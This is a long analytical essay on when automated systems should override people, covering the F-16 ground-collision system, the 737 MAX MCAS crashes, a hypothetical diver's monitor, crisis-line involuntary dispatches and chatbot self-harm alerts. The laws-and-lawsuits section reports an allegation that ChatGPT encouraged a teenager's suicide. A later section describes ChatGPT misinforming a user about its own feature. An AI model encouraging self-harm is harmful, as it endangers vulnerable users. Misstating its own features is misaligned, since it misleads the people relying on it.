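Engineers have long used a ten-level scale of automation. At the lowest level, the human does the whole job until handing it to the computer to carry out. At the highest, the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone. In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues asked 15 engineers who had worked on the F-16's automatic system to name the highest level they would be comfortable with. Twelve chose level seven, at which the computer does the whole job and must then tell the human what it did. That is surprisingly high for a system that takes the controls from a fighter pilot, but the system's design explains their choice.

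### How the F-16 system takes control

The system that saved O'Sullivan's student is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. It prevents *controlled flight into terrain*, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* cites US Air Force statistics in which such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

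Niedober and colleagues describe five steps:

1. A navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain.
2. Software projects the aircraft's path over the map.
3. It builds a profile of the nearby ground, based on the aircraft's position and current manoeuvre.
4. It compares the projected path with the profile.
5. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5g and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

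The designers followed three principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede, avoid collision. Shapiro explains that the system must first avoid endangering the aircraft or pilot, for example by exceeding the limits of either. Second, it must let the pilot fly low, use weapons against ground targets and fly in close formation. Preventing crashes, the system's purpose, comes third. The designers therefore accepted that it would miss some crashes it might have prevented by acting sooner, though their tests indicated that it would still prevent 98% of collisions.

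To make "do not impede" precise, the engineers had to learn when an intervention feels premature. In tests that began with Swedish help in 1997, pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. Earlier efforts had measured the pilot's margin as height above the ground, but these engineers measured it as time. They found that a recovery should begin no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground.

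The 1.5 seconds also had to cover every error in the map, the sensors and the predicted recovery. If those errors had added up to three seconds, the system would have had to start the recovery earlier than pilots would accept or risk starting it too late.

This limit also explains why the engineers did not settle for a better warning. A pilot who knows what is going on needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery, so a useful warning has to come at least two seconds before the last moment when recovery can begin. Pilots regard that as too early, and Niedober and colleagues conclude that no warning system can avoid being a nuisance. Shapiro mentions a prompt to the pilot before the system takes over, but few pilots could act on it in time if it came within the 1.5 seconds.

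Some pilots turned off older warning systems, and a study in 2005–06 found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite the warning systems added to aircraft. In the F-16, taking control for a few seconds was therefore less intrusive than an effective warning would have been. A designer who assumes that a warning is always the mildest response could choose the more intrusive option.

### The system's record

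The system entered service in 2014, and published counts of the pilots and aircraft it has saved differ slightly. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Aviationist reports a 2022 Air Force count of 12 F-16s and three F-22s. If those 12 F-16s are the same ones Lockheed Martin counted, the total is probably 16 people, because the F-22 has one seat.

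Each of these is a judgement about what would otherwise have happened. O'Sullivan could not tell whether the system or the student had righted the jet until the cockpit recording settled it. Describing what appears to be the same incident, Lockheed Martin says the student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

Other air arms have found this record persuasive. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the US Navy and Marine Corps are moving from warnings to automatic recovery in their F/A-18s. The Navy believes automatic recovery could have prevented several fatal crashes. Israel is also buying a system for its F-16s that can take control in an emergency, according to Walla's *בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* (2026).

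### Why waiting until the last moment respects the pilot

Until the last moment, a capable pilot can do everything they could do without the system, including diving, flying low, changing their mind and pulling up late. After that, the system removes only the option of hitting the ground. Unless the pilot means to crash, this is like Mill's example of stopping someone from crossing an unsafe bridge, but with almost no uncertainty.

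Waiting also provides evidence about the pilot's state. Almost any pilot who was awake and understood the situation would have pulled up by then, so not pulling up is like failing to answer a response check. The system does not have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or fixated on a target, because the same manoeuvre helps in every case. It therefore does not have to infer decision-making capacity from sensor data, which is difficult.

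Lockheed Martin says that the system also has an override function, so a conscious pilot who disagrees can still overrule it. The system returns control to the pilot within seconds, and the flight can usually continue.

### Whether a diver's monitor could wait

A monitor can calculate the last moment to intervene for a pilot quite precisely from a map and the laws of motion. That moment is less clear for a diver, because it depends on the diver's body, which sensors measure poorly, and divers vary widely in how they cope with low oxygen.

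This uncertainty takes some authority away from the diver, because the monitor has to act early to be reasonably sure of acting in time. If engineers can predict the last safe moment only to within two minutes, the monitor has to act two minutes before its best estimate, and many capable divers would have dealt with the problem in those two minutes. If better sensors cut the error to 20 seconds, the monitor could wait another minute and 40 seconds before intervening.

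Delay is also more dangerous underwater. A pull-up that begins at the last moment can leave the pilot unharmed, but a diver who is short of oxygen may suffer brain damage before an ascent ends. Capable divers are also more likely than pilots to have a reason to refuse, such as finishing a decompression stop or staying with a teammate.

The F-16's order of principles works because the recovery is nearly harmless when the system performs properly. A forced ascent always carries some risk, so a monitor that put "do no harm" strictly first would never start one. The designer of an ascent monitor therefore cannot apply the F-16's order literally and has to weigh one harm against another, as the threshold rule does.

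The closest underwater equivalent of the F-16's automatic pull-up is probably an automatic change of breathing gas. It takes seconds, the diver can reverse it, and the dive can go on. A monitor could therefore reasonably act as the F-16 does, late, briefly and without waiting for the diver's approval. It would still have to choose the right mixture, because pure oxygen at 20 metres has a pressure of three atmospheres, more than twice the level that endangers a submerged diver's brain.

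### When the crew cannot take control back

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner shows how much the F-16's protections matter. Its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up. Boeing did not design MCAS to rescue incapable pilots, but in two crashes it worked against crews who were fully able to fly.

The crashes of a Lion Air flight in 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in 2019 killed 346 people. In both, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave false readings. MCAS relied on that one sensor and repeatedly forced the aircraft into dives until the pilots could no longer pull out, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

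The pilots had switches that cut power to the motor MCAS used, but to use them in time they had to work out what was wrong, and most had never heard of MCAS. After an investigation, the US House Transportation Committee accused Boeing of concealing the software's existence from pilots, according to Claims Journal's *Boeing, FAA Failures To Blame For 737 Max Crashes* (2020). The committee's *Final Committee Report* also says that Boeing rejected the idea of an indicator light for MCAS.

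Boeing had reason to doubt that pilots would react fast enough. Federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds, but in a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted activation. He called the condition "catastrophic", according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. CBS News reports that during development one engineer asked about repeated activations and another employee questioned the use of a single sensor.

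The approval process did not catch the problem. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* describes a draft FAA review, which found that Boeing had met every certification requirement but implied that the assumptions about reaction time were faulty. A navy could likewise approve a monitor because it has a cancel button, even if divers cannot use it in time.

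A diver's monitor could easily fail the way MCAS did. Suppose a faulty oxygen sensor reads low. The monitor starts an ascent, the diver cancels it, and ten seconds later the monitor starts another on the same false reading. The diver has to keep cancelling ascents while looking for the fault. After a cancellation, the monitor should not start another ascent without new evidence, such as a missed response check or a low reading from a different sensor.

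This protection also lets a diver with narcosis cancel the ascent, and the monitor may then wait for evidence that comes too late. A diver who fears their own confusion more than a sensor fault could agree beforehand to a weaker veto.

The FAA required MCAS to use two sensors before the aircraft could fly passengers again. Two sensors can reveal a disagreement but not which one is right. Three allow a majority vote, but sensors of the same type and age may fail together. A monitor whose sensors disagree should normally report this and leave the ascent to the diver or supervisor.

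### Four ways to control an ascent

The designs below all concern a diver whose monitor reports a dangerous lack of oxygen. The answers in the table depend on details explained in the discussion after it.

| Design | Is control meaningful? | Is it appropriate? | Does it respect the diver's authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine acts alone on terms the diver agreed to | Yes, unless meaningful control requires someone who can intervene | Yes, if no human could respond in time | Yes, if the terms fit the situation |
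| A supervisor surfaces a competent diver who refuses | Yes | Arguably | No |
| A supervisor has ten seconds to approve the ascent | Usually not | Only for a question that takes ten seconds to answer | Only if the diver knew how little the supervisor could check |
| A machine uses thresholds that nobody in the unit understands | Hardly, even if its makers understand it | No, even if it has been reliable so far | No |

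**A machine acting alone on agreed terms.** Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish direct control, such as the power to override a machine's decision, from indirect control, which depends on how far people can trust the machine's performance. This design allows only indirect control. They quote an American statement to the UN weapons talks that "judgment can be implemented through the use of automation". That seems a fair description here, because the diver made the judgement on deck and the machine carries it out.

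This design, like any automatic ascent that nobody can stop, can meet the tracking and tracing conditions but not the training tool's requirement that a human be able to intervene. Giving the diver a veto would fix that in most cases and would also help when something happens that the terms do not cover. The main reason to omit the veto is that a confused diver might use it, so the diver should be the one who decides to give it up.

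Whether the design is appropriate depends on the time available. It suits a diver who has stopped responding far from help, but it is hard to justify in a slower emergency when a supervisor is free to talk to the diver.

A well-informed supervisor with enough time can meet the standards for both meaningful and appropriate human control and still wrong a competent diver by surfacing them against their will, because neither standard specifies who is entitled to decide.

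A designer can make this wrong harder to commit by keeping the forced-ascent button locked unless the diver misses a response check or the supervisor records that other people are in danger. Otherwise, the supervisor could order the diver up, and the diver would either ascend or be held accountable for disobeying. The supervisor should also be able to unlock the button by stating why they think the diver cannot decide, because a diver may pass the check while plainly talking nonsense over the voice link.

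Ten seconds is too little time for a remote supervisor to judge whether to approve the machine's intervention, even though this design involves more human control on paper than a machine acting alone. Boeing's test pilot needed more than ten seconds to deal with a single fault, and he was already at the controls. The supervisor would have to read the alarm, recall the diver's instructions, consider any decompression stops and check whether the diver's gas is safe to breathe at the surface. Most supervisors would approve by reflex instead.

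The approval step may then do more harm than good. It delays the rescue by up to ten seconds and exposes the supervisor to blame for mistakes they had no real chance to prevent. It also misleads a diver who agreed to the monitor because they expected a human to check each ascent.

Ten seconds can be enough for a narrower question, since a supervisor who has followed the dive for an hour may know at once whether the diver is keeping still on purpose. The design is better if the supervisor reads the diver's instructions beforehand, sees the readings as they worsen and has only that question left when the alarm sounds. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* considers human involvement over a system's whole life, and this supervisor's most useful work would likewise come before the emergency.

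Suppose a supplier trains a model on thousands of dives, and it detects incapacity better than any simple rule, but nobody in the unit understands its thresholds. An engineer at the supplier might satisfy the tracing condition, but that would not help anyone on the boat. Boeing's engineers knew about MCAS, but the crews still could not control it.

The supplier could also argue that the design is appropriate because the training tool's card allows less oversight of systems with proven reliability. But a monitor that was reliable on past dives may not be reliable on a cold night dive with a new gas mixture. A unit that doesn't understand the thresholds cannot tell when it is diving outside the conditions in which the monitor proved reliable.

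Everyone in the unit needs to know roughly what triggers an ascent, when the readings are unreliable, what happens if a sensor fails and how to stop the machine, though they don't need to understand every calculation in the model. Without this knowledge the diver's consent is also weak, because agreeing to an ascent "if I am incapable" means little if nobody can tell the diver what the machine counts as incapable.

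Of these designs, a human has the most control during the emergency when a supervisor surfaces a diver who refuses, and nearly the least when the machine acts on the diver's own terms. Yet the second design respects the diver more. The project team therefore cannot decide whether to override a diver by choosing the design with the most human control.

### Matching the decision to the emergency

A single dive can involve several kinds of emergency, so who decides should depend on the kind. The table shows one possible way to divide authority for a diver who has agreed to automatic help.

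| Emergency | Who decides | What the monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide rising slowly | The diver, then the supervisor if the diver stops making sense | Warns the diver and shows the supervisor the trend |
| Low oxygen, with suitable spare gas | The monitor | Changes the gas at once and tells the diver, who can reverse it |
| Low oxygen, no spare gas, diver responsive | The diver | Warns the diver and calls the nearest teammate |
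| Low oxygen, no spare gas, diver unresponsive | The monitor, unless a teammate or the supervisor vetoes it | Calls for help and starts an ascent if an ascent is likely to help |
| Convulsion | Diving doctors and the diver, beforehand | Calls for help and follows the agreed procedure |
| Sensors disagree | The diver, or the supervisor if the diver does not answer | Reports the disagreement and starts no ascent by itself |

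Everyone also has to know who is in control at any moment. If the supervisor thinks the monitor has started an ascent, but it is still waiting for approval, the diver gets no help from either. The diver's and supervisor's displays should both show whether an ascent is under way, who started it and who can stop it.

Control should also return to the diver as soon as they can use it. A diver who regains consciousness halfway up and passes a check that they understand the situation should be able to slow the ascent or pause for a decompression stop. An F-16 pilot gets back an aircraft that is already flying safely, but a diver may regain control during the ascent, so the display should first show their depth, remaining gas and any missed stops.

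## When the stated wish is to die

In the diver's case, a sensor shows that the gas has failed, and the diver's answer separately shows whether they want help. When someone says that they want to die, the same words reveal the danger and express the refusal. If a monitor treats the wish as proof that the person cannot decide, no suicidal person could refuse help, however clearly they reasoned. But a monitor that always follows the wish will do nothing in most of the cases it is meant to detect.

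A response check does not help much either. A suicidal person may be awake, coherent and entirely right about the danger.

### Whether a suicidal person can decide

Someone in a suicidal crisis may pass most of a capacity test. They can understand that they would die, remember it and say what they want. It is usually less clear whether they can weigh the alternatives.

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, which anyone in the United States can call or text at 988, relies on this doubt when it sends help without consent. (In Britain and Ireland, Samaritans answer on 116 123.) Its *Why might the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline utilize any sort of intervention* (2024) cites research that suicidal distress can stop people from considering other ways to reduce their pain, which is called *cognitive constriction*. Psychosis, alcohol or drugs may impair judgement further. The Lifeline also cites evidence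 that people usually remain ambivalent about dying throughout a crisis.

Suicidal intent can also pass quickly. *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?* (Drapeau, 2024) describes a study in which Madelyn Gould and colleagues examined 491 calls to American crisis centres in 2012, all involving imminent risk. In 192 of them, or 39%, the counsellor judged that the risk had fallen enough during the call to make a rescue unnecessary. If judgement is impaired and the crisis will probably pass, a brief intervention is soft paternalism.

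This argument is good but limited. Competent people are often torn about important decisions, so ambivalence does not mean that a person lacks capacity. The Lifeline also infers ambivalence partly from the person's choice to call a service whose stated purpose is to prevent suicide, a choice that someone who confides in a general-purpose chatbot has not made. The argument weakens as the intervention gets longer, because a wish that persists through weeks of treatment and conversation is hard to describe as passing.

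A stated wish to die is probably best treated as a strong reason to find out more. Feinberg's reasoning about the man who is about to maim himself would justify delaying the person and talking to them, but it would also require giving them a real chance to show that they have capacity, which most automated monitors don't do.

### The death of Kerrie Wooltorton

Kerrie Wooltorton was 26 and reportedly depressed because she could not have a child. After harming herself at home in England, she called an ambulance and gave hospital staff a letter asking them to keep her comfortable and not to try to save her life. Her doctors believed she had capacity and feared that treating her would be an assault, so they let her die. The coroner said any treatment without her consent would have been unlawful.

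BMJ's *Can Saving a Life be the Wrong Thing to Do?* (2009), a post on the *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, argues that the doctors acted rightly, both legally and ethically. Wooltorton was conscious when she arrived, so her refusal at the time was decisive, although press coverage concentrated on the letter. The letter mattered more once she could no longer speak. At that point, a patient's best interests would often favour saving their life, but the post finds little room for doubt when someone with clear mental capacity has refused so recently.

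The legal rule that protected Ms B, who had her ventilator switched off, is that a competent refusal of treatment is decisive. Whether it applied to Wooltorton depends on whether she had capacity, which is much harder to determine. Depression does not by itself remove capacity, but it can make a person unable to believe that their life might improve, and then they cannot properly weigh staying alive. Separately, the Mental Health Act 1983 lets doctors in England detain some people and treat them for a mental disorder even if they have capacity.

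Her call for an ambulance could easily have misled a monitor. By the Lifeline's reasoning, the call would suggest that part of her wanted to live, but she wrote in her letter that she would call because she wanted to be comfortable. Only people able to read the letter and talk to her could judge which explanation was right.

### When the American crisis line sends help without consent

A 988 counsellor would have had to send help to Wooltorton whatever she said. 988 Lifeline's *Suicide Safety Policy* (2024) requires counsellors to first try to agree on a less invasive plan. If someone at imminent risk remains "unwilling and/or unable" to secure their own safety, or has already begun an attempt, the counsellor must request emergency services "with or without" their consent.

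The policy treats unwilling and unable callers alike, with no test of capacity. It therefore permits hard paternalism, although the Lifeline defends it mostly with soft paternalist reasons. This may be the only workable rule, because a counsellor on the phone to a stranger may have no reliable way to assess capacity. But under it, a competent caller can persuade the counsellor not to send help only by becoming safer or seeming safer.

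The safeguards concern how the counsellor reaches the decision. A supervisor must be available at all hours, and ideally approves the request beforehand. A supervisor must review every dispatch, ideally within 72 hours. The accompanying guide, *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024)*, says this review reinforces the accountability needed "when an individual's right to choose is taken away". The review form covers whether the counsellor looked for a psychiatric advance directive, a person's record of how they want to be treated in a crisis. The directive might change who responds, but under the policy, it can't prevent a dispatch.

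Drapeau reports that centres collecting data on imminent risk answered about 1.97 million calls between late 2019 and 2023 and sent emergency services in response to only 2.0% of them. The centres recorded 16,402 of these dispatches as involuntary, or about 0.8% of all calls. Roughly a quarter of callers at imminent risk had a voluntary dispatch, and roughly another quarter had an involuntary one.

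These figures are rough, because centres chose whether to report and did not all use the categories in the same way. In a 2007 sample of four centres, the share of calls that led to a rescue ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. This seventeenfold difference suggests that a caller's chance of an override depended partly on who answered, though callers may also have differed between centres.

The greater worry was once that crisis lines intervened too little. Brian Mishara and colleagues listened in on crisis lines in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 calls during which a suicide attempt was under way. Counsellors sent help in only six and started no rescue in ten. In eight, the caller changed their mind. According to Drapeau, the weak response led the Lifeline to write its first guidelines on imminent risk.

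### Whether sending help saves lives

Crisis lines appear to help. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed 437 suicidal callers, on average 13 days after their call. Nearly 98% said the call had helped, and 88.1% said it had stopped them from killing themselves. But the counsellors did not invite callers who needed emergency services to take part, so the study did not assess rescue without consent.

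Most research on dispatches comes from the Veterans Crisis Line, a related American service. *Behavioral Health Care Use After Initiation of Emergency Dispatches* (Britton, Bohnert and colleagues, 2025) studied 217,541 veterans who had contacted it. Within a month of a dispatch, 85.9% of veterans already using mental health or addiction care from the Department of Veterans Affairs had used it again, and 62.2% of those not already using it had done so. Dispatches also made a psychiatric hospital stay more likely. Dispatches are meant to get people into care, but these results don't show whether they keep people alive.

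Persuasion may get more people into care than sending police or an ambulance. *Health-related outcomes among veterans identified as being at increased risk* (2023) found that 86.3% of veterans who agreed to travel to a health facility arrived there, compared with 62.9% of those for whom the line's counsellors called police or an ambulance. The comparison is biased against dispatches, because counsellors presumably called the police for people who were less willing to go.

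It is apparently still unknown whether emergency dispatches reduce deaths. NIH RePORTER's *A Multi-Method Examination of Veteran Crisis Line Emergency Dispatches* describes a government project to study their effects and notes that there was little research on what the crisis line's interventions achieve.

Some evidence suggests that involuntary commitment, which can follow a dispatch, can do harm. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, some doctors commit patients to hospital more readily than others, and chance largely determines which doctor a patient sees. This let economists estimate the effect of commitment on patients about whom doctors would disagree. These patients make up about 43% of people evaluated, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Federal Reserve's blog. MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025) reports that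 commitment nearly doubled their risk of death by suicide or overdose in the following months.

deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, objects that the patients in hospital may simply have been sicker, and that deaths are too rare for a sample of this size. The first objection works only if sicker patients tended to see the stricter doctors, which is what the study's design is meant to rule out. The second is harder to dismiss. Even if the result is right, it does not apply to patients whom nearly every doctor would commit. But a monitor with a low threshold would mostly add judgement calls.

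### Services that refuse to override callers

Trans Lifeline, a peer-run American hotline for transgender people, opposes sending help without consent. In *The Problem With 988* (2024), it calls for "the end of non-consensual interventions" and more investment in care that depends on consent. The paper's glossary counts coerced agreement as non-consensual. If a caller says yes only because the police will come anyway, 988 might record the dispatch as voluntary while Trans Lifeline might consider it involuntary.

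The Lifeline concedes much of this criticism. It tells counsellors that police encounters can injure or kill people in crisis, and that Black and disabled people, among others, face particular risks. A forced rescue can leave someone traumatised, ashamed and in debt for an ambulance they did not want, and it may deter them from seeking help again. In *Ambivalence About Receiving an Emergency Dispatch Following Crisis Line Contact* (2025), 40 veterans who had received a dispatch said the line may have saved their lives, but they also described police involvement as hostile and said it may have kept them from contacting the line again.

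Deterrence could matter even if forced rescues are rare, because it can affect anyone who might call. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a crisis line sends help without consent to 800 of every 100,000 callers and saves 80 of them. If fear of the police keeps another 5,000 people from calling, and a call would have saved 1.6% of them, the policy leads to as many deaths as it prevents. This fear is common. In a 2023 poll of 5,052 American adults that Drapeau cites, 41% worried that contacting 988 would bring the police. Nobody seems to know how many of them would avoid calling as a result.

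A service that never overrides anyone may reach people who would call nobody else, but some of its callers will die when a rescue would have saved them, including some who were unable to make that decision for themselves. It seems reasonable for both kinds of service to exist, provided callers can find out beforehand which kind they are calling.

### What chatbot companies do

People now tell chatbots things they tell nobody else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents, best friend and therapist had not known she was suicidal, but she had confided in OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, for months. It suggested she contact 988, but it had no way to alert anyone.

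OpenAI's policy in August 2025 distinguished danger to others from danger to oneself, much as Mill did. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, human reviewers would examine conversations in which users planned to harm others, and might refer an imminent threat to the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI has since added ways to alert someone other than the police. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can receive a notice if the system detects acute distress. In September 2025, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that if a user under 18 was suicidal, OpenAI would try to reach the parents, and would contact the authorities if it could not reach them and harm was imminent. Meta also alerts parents, according to The Verge Today's *Chatgpt trusted contact emergency self harm notification* (2026).

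OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional arrangement for adults that started in May 2026. The user names another adult, who has to accept. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern about self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify this contact and encourages the user to get in touch with them first. A "small team" of trained people then reviews the case. If they agree it looks serious, the contact receives a short notice with the general reason but no transcript. OpenAI aims to finish each review within an hour.

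This is much closer to the diver's agreement on deck than to a 988 dispatch, because the user chooses the contact while well and knows roughly what will trigger a notice. But the user can remove the contact at any time, apparently even after being warned that a notice may follow, so the arrangement is not a self-binding instruction. Users can also decline to name anyone, although the announcement describes no way to switch off the detection.

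The contact then has to make the hardest decision. OpenAI advises contacts to respect the person's choice not to talk if they seem able to stay safe, and to call emergency services if they may be in immediate danger. The notice states that contacts are not responsible for keeping the person safe. A friend may well know the user better than any reviewer, but may have no training and be hundreds of miles away. Users should probably talk to their contact in advance about whether they would want the police called.

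An optional safeguard also can't help people who don't know it exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer who created a new account found that ChatGPT did not mention Trusted Contact. When she asked about it, the chatbot at first suggested that she was thinking of another app. The feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and OpenAI reported "good adoption" without giving a number. The psychologist Jennifer Lockman pointed out that suicidal people often believe they are a burden and that others would be better off without them, so those most at risk may be reluctant to name anyone. Asking users to name a contact at sign-up, before any crisis, would partly address this problem.

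### Laws and lawsuits

Most legal pressure concerns failures to intervene. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and that the company deliberately weakened its safeguards, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. A week later OpenAI promised new protections by the end of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* says that a court has since coordinated a number of similar cases into a single proceeding in California.

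The diver's monitor has no influence on whether the diver wants to surface, but these allegations suggest that a chatbot may help to form the wish it is supposed to detect. If it did, the wish would be less voluntary, and the company could hardly cite respect for the user's autonomy as its reason for doing nothing.

New York and California now require companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service. Neither law requires a company to send anyone to help, so each company must decide whether to go further. Lawsuits over deaths give companies a reason to alert people too readily, because a needless alert can damage a friendship or expose a secret but is much less likely than a death to lead to a trial.

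### How well the systems detect danger

Published tests mostly measure how a chatbot replies, which is not quite the same as whether it notices danger. Moen (2026) collects several in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*. In one, none of 29 mental health chatbots met the full standard for responding to a crisis. In another, a consumer health chatbot displayed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 test cases involving suicidal thoughts. In newer research that Nix (2026) reports in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help.

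In October 2025, OpenAI said it had cut unsafe responses in conversations about suicide and self-harm by about 65%, Denver7 reported. In 2026, the company reported a further 39% improvement in safe responses in such cases on the model that was then ChatGPT's default. Neither figure measures what share of people in danger the system misses, or what share of its alerts concern people who were never in danger.

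The only figure resembling a detection rate comes from the parents' lawsuit. Briefly's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people"* repeats the lawsuit's statement that OpenAI's technology detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. Even a system that accurate could flag more people who aren't suicidal than people who are, because suicidal users are a tiny minority. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which NPR calculates would be about 1.35 million people if ChatGPT has 900 million users. If the system wrongly flagged 0.2% of everyone else, it would flag about 1.8 million more people, many of whom might be novelists, nurses or worried friends.

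### What a human reviewer adds

A reviewer can often recognise the novelist. Reviewers can also answer to the user for the decision to send a notice, and the tracing condition of meaningful control requires someone who can. But they can only read what the user wrote, since OpenAI's announcement describes no conversation between reviewer and user. A crisis counsellor can ask what the person meant, hear them hesitate and try to agree on a plan. Reviewers can therefore judge reasonably well whether a conversation looks serious, but they are poorly placed to judge whether the user has capacity.

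The number of conversations also limits what reviewers can do. If each review took ten minutes, reading the conversations of 1.35 million people a week would take about 5,600 full-time reviewers. A small team can manage only because it reviews far fewer cases. If 1% of those people had named a contact, reviewing their conversations would take about 56 reviewers, before allowing for false alarms, nights and busy periods. If the feature became popular and the team did not grow, reviewers would have to skim, much like the supervisor with ten seconds to approve a diver's ascent, or miss the one-hour target.

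Even an hour is too long for someone in immediate danger. When users name a contact, they could choose whether a notice should wait for a reviewer or go out at once. Immediate notices would cause more false alarms, but users who chose them would have accepted that in advance. That choice would be appropriate control for a message to a friend, even though no human checked the message first.

The same review would not justify sending the police to someone who had refused help. The reviewer would have neither the user's agreement nor good evidence of incapacity, and a mistake could lead to the user's detention or death. Before sending the police, a company would need to have a trained person talk to the user, as crisis lines do, and it would need enough such people to answer within minutes.

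## Testing acceptance before use and reviewing each override afterwards

People who fear an override may avoid calling a crisis line, and divers who fear one may switch the monitor off. A monitor that most divers refuse to use will save very few of them, so a navy needs to know before deployment whether its divers will accept an automatic ascent. Their acceptance would not show that an ascent was justified, because people sometimes accept being wronged.

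### How people judge a robot that forces treatment

Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues (2023), in *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, asked people to judge a nurse in a short story set in 2035. A doctor tells the nurse to make sure a patient takes some medicine because the patient may be in danger without it. The patient refuses, and the nurse has reason to think the medicine is not absolutely necessary. The nurse then either forces the patient to take it or disobeys the doctor. Some participants read about a human nurse and others about a robot. Their answers to ten questions gave the nurse a score from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

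In the first of four experiments, a robot nurse that used force scored 0.97 points lower than a human nurse who did the same. When the nurse respected the refusal, the robot and the human scored about equally. The later experiments changed the story to see whether the gap would disappear.

| What the researchers varied | People analysed | How much lower the robot scored when it used force |
|---|---|---|
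| Nothing further | 135 | 0.97 |
| The nurse's competence | 981 | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| Whether the patient was alive the next day | 267 | 0.56 if alive, 0.70 if dead |
| Whether the doctor was human or an AI | 500 | About 0.7 on average |

The last figure is an estimate. Laakasuo and colleagues report 1.44, but their test statistics suggest that this is the sum of the gaps for the two kinds of doctor. The samples in the table total 1,883 people, although the abstract gives 2,150.

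The gap persisted through every change, so it probably doesn't come from assuming that robots are bad at their jobs. Competence reversed participants' preferences for human nurses but not for robots. Participants preferred, by 0.35 points, that an incompetent human nurse obey the doctor and use force, but they preferred that a competent one disobey. When the doctor was an AI, participants approved most of a robot nurse that disobeyed it.

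The use of force mattered more than who used it. In the last experiment, whether the nurse used force accounted for about 17% of the variation in scores that other factors left unexplained, while the extra objection to force by a robot accounted for about 6%. If divers react similarly, having a human control forced ascents would remove only a small part of their objection.

Laakasuo and colleagues also read the story to 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of autonomy that they forgot a robot was involved. Some thought it would be even worse for a human to use force, because the human would know what they were doing. But many said that a patient could at least ask a human nurse for reasons.

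A later online experiment used a milder story, in which a patient with no cognitive problems refused an unpleasant medicine. The 524 participants, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, each read one of eight versions. A human or robot nurse urged the patient to take the medicine, stressing either the benefits of taking it or the harms of not taking it. The nurse then either respected her refusal or told her she would have to take it, without using force. Participants again preferred the nurse who respected the refusal (5.16 against 4.54 out of 7), but whether the nurse was a robot made no significant difference. The special objection to robots may therefore depend on physical force, although the two studies also differed in other ways. If so, it would apply more to an automatic ascent than to an insistent warning.

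In the same experiment, participants rated the nurse who respected the refusal as much warmer than the one who did not (4.88 against 3.39), but slightly less competent (4.83 against 5.14) and less trustworthy (5.11 against 5.37). The difference in trust appeared only when the nurse had stressed the benefits. If a navy asks divers only whether they trust the monitor, the monitor could therefore score well even if they think it behaves wrongly.

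More recent work is less specific. In *Cautious optimism*, Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025) asked 20 people in the UK, most from minority or marginalised groups, about medical AI. All were worried about some kind of harm, and the harms they raised included harm to autonomy. They thought regulators were mainly responsible for dealing with such harms. But the study has limited relevance to overrides, because the example they discussed was a hospital triage system whose findings a practitioner checks.

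A navy cannot infer from this how divers would judge a rescue. The Finnish patient did not strictly need the medicine, and neither story's patient had agreed to anything beforehand. A closer test would vary whether the diver had consented, whether they could still decide, and whether they would otherwise have died. Even then, participants would be judging someone else's emergency and would not have to dive with the monitor themselves.

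### Pilots who live with an automatic override

F-16 pilots have to fly with an automatic ground collision avoidance system that can overrule them. Niedober and colleagues report that 65% of test pilots and 80% of the 15 engineers chose a machine that acts first and then reports what it did to the human. They were choosing the highest level of automation they would be comfortable with, so they may prefer a lower one.

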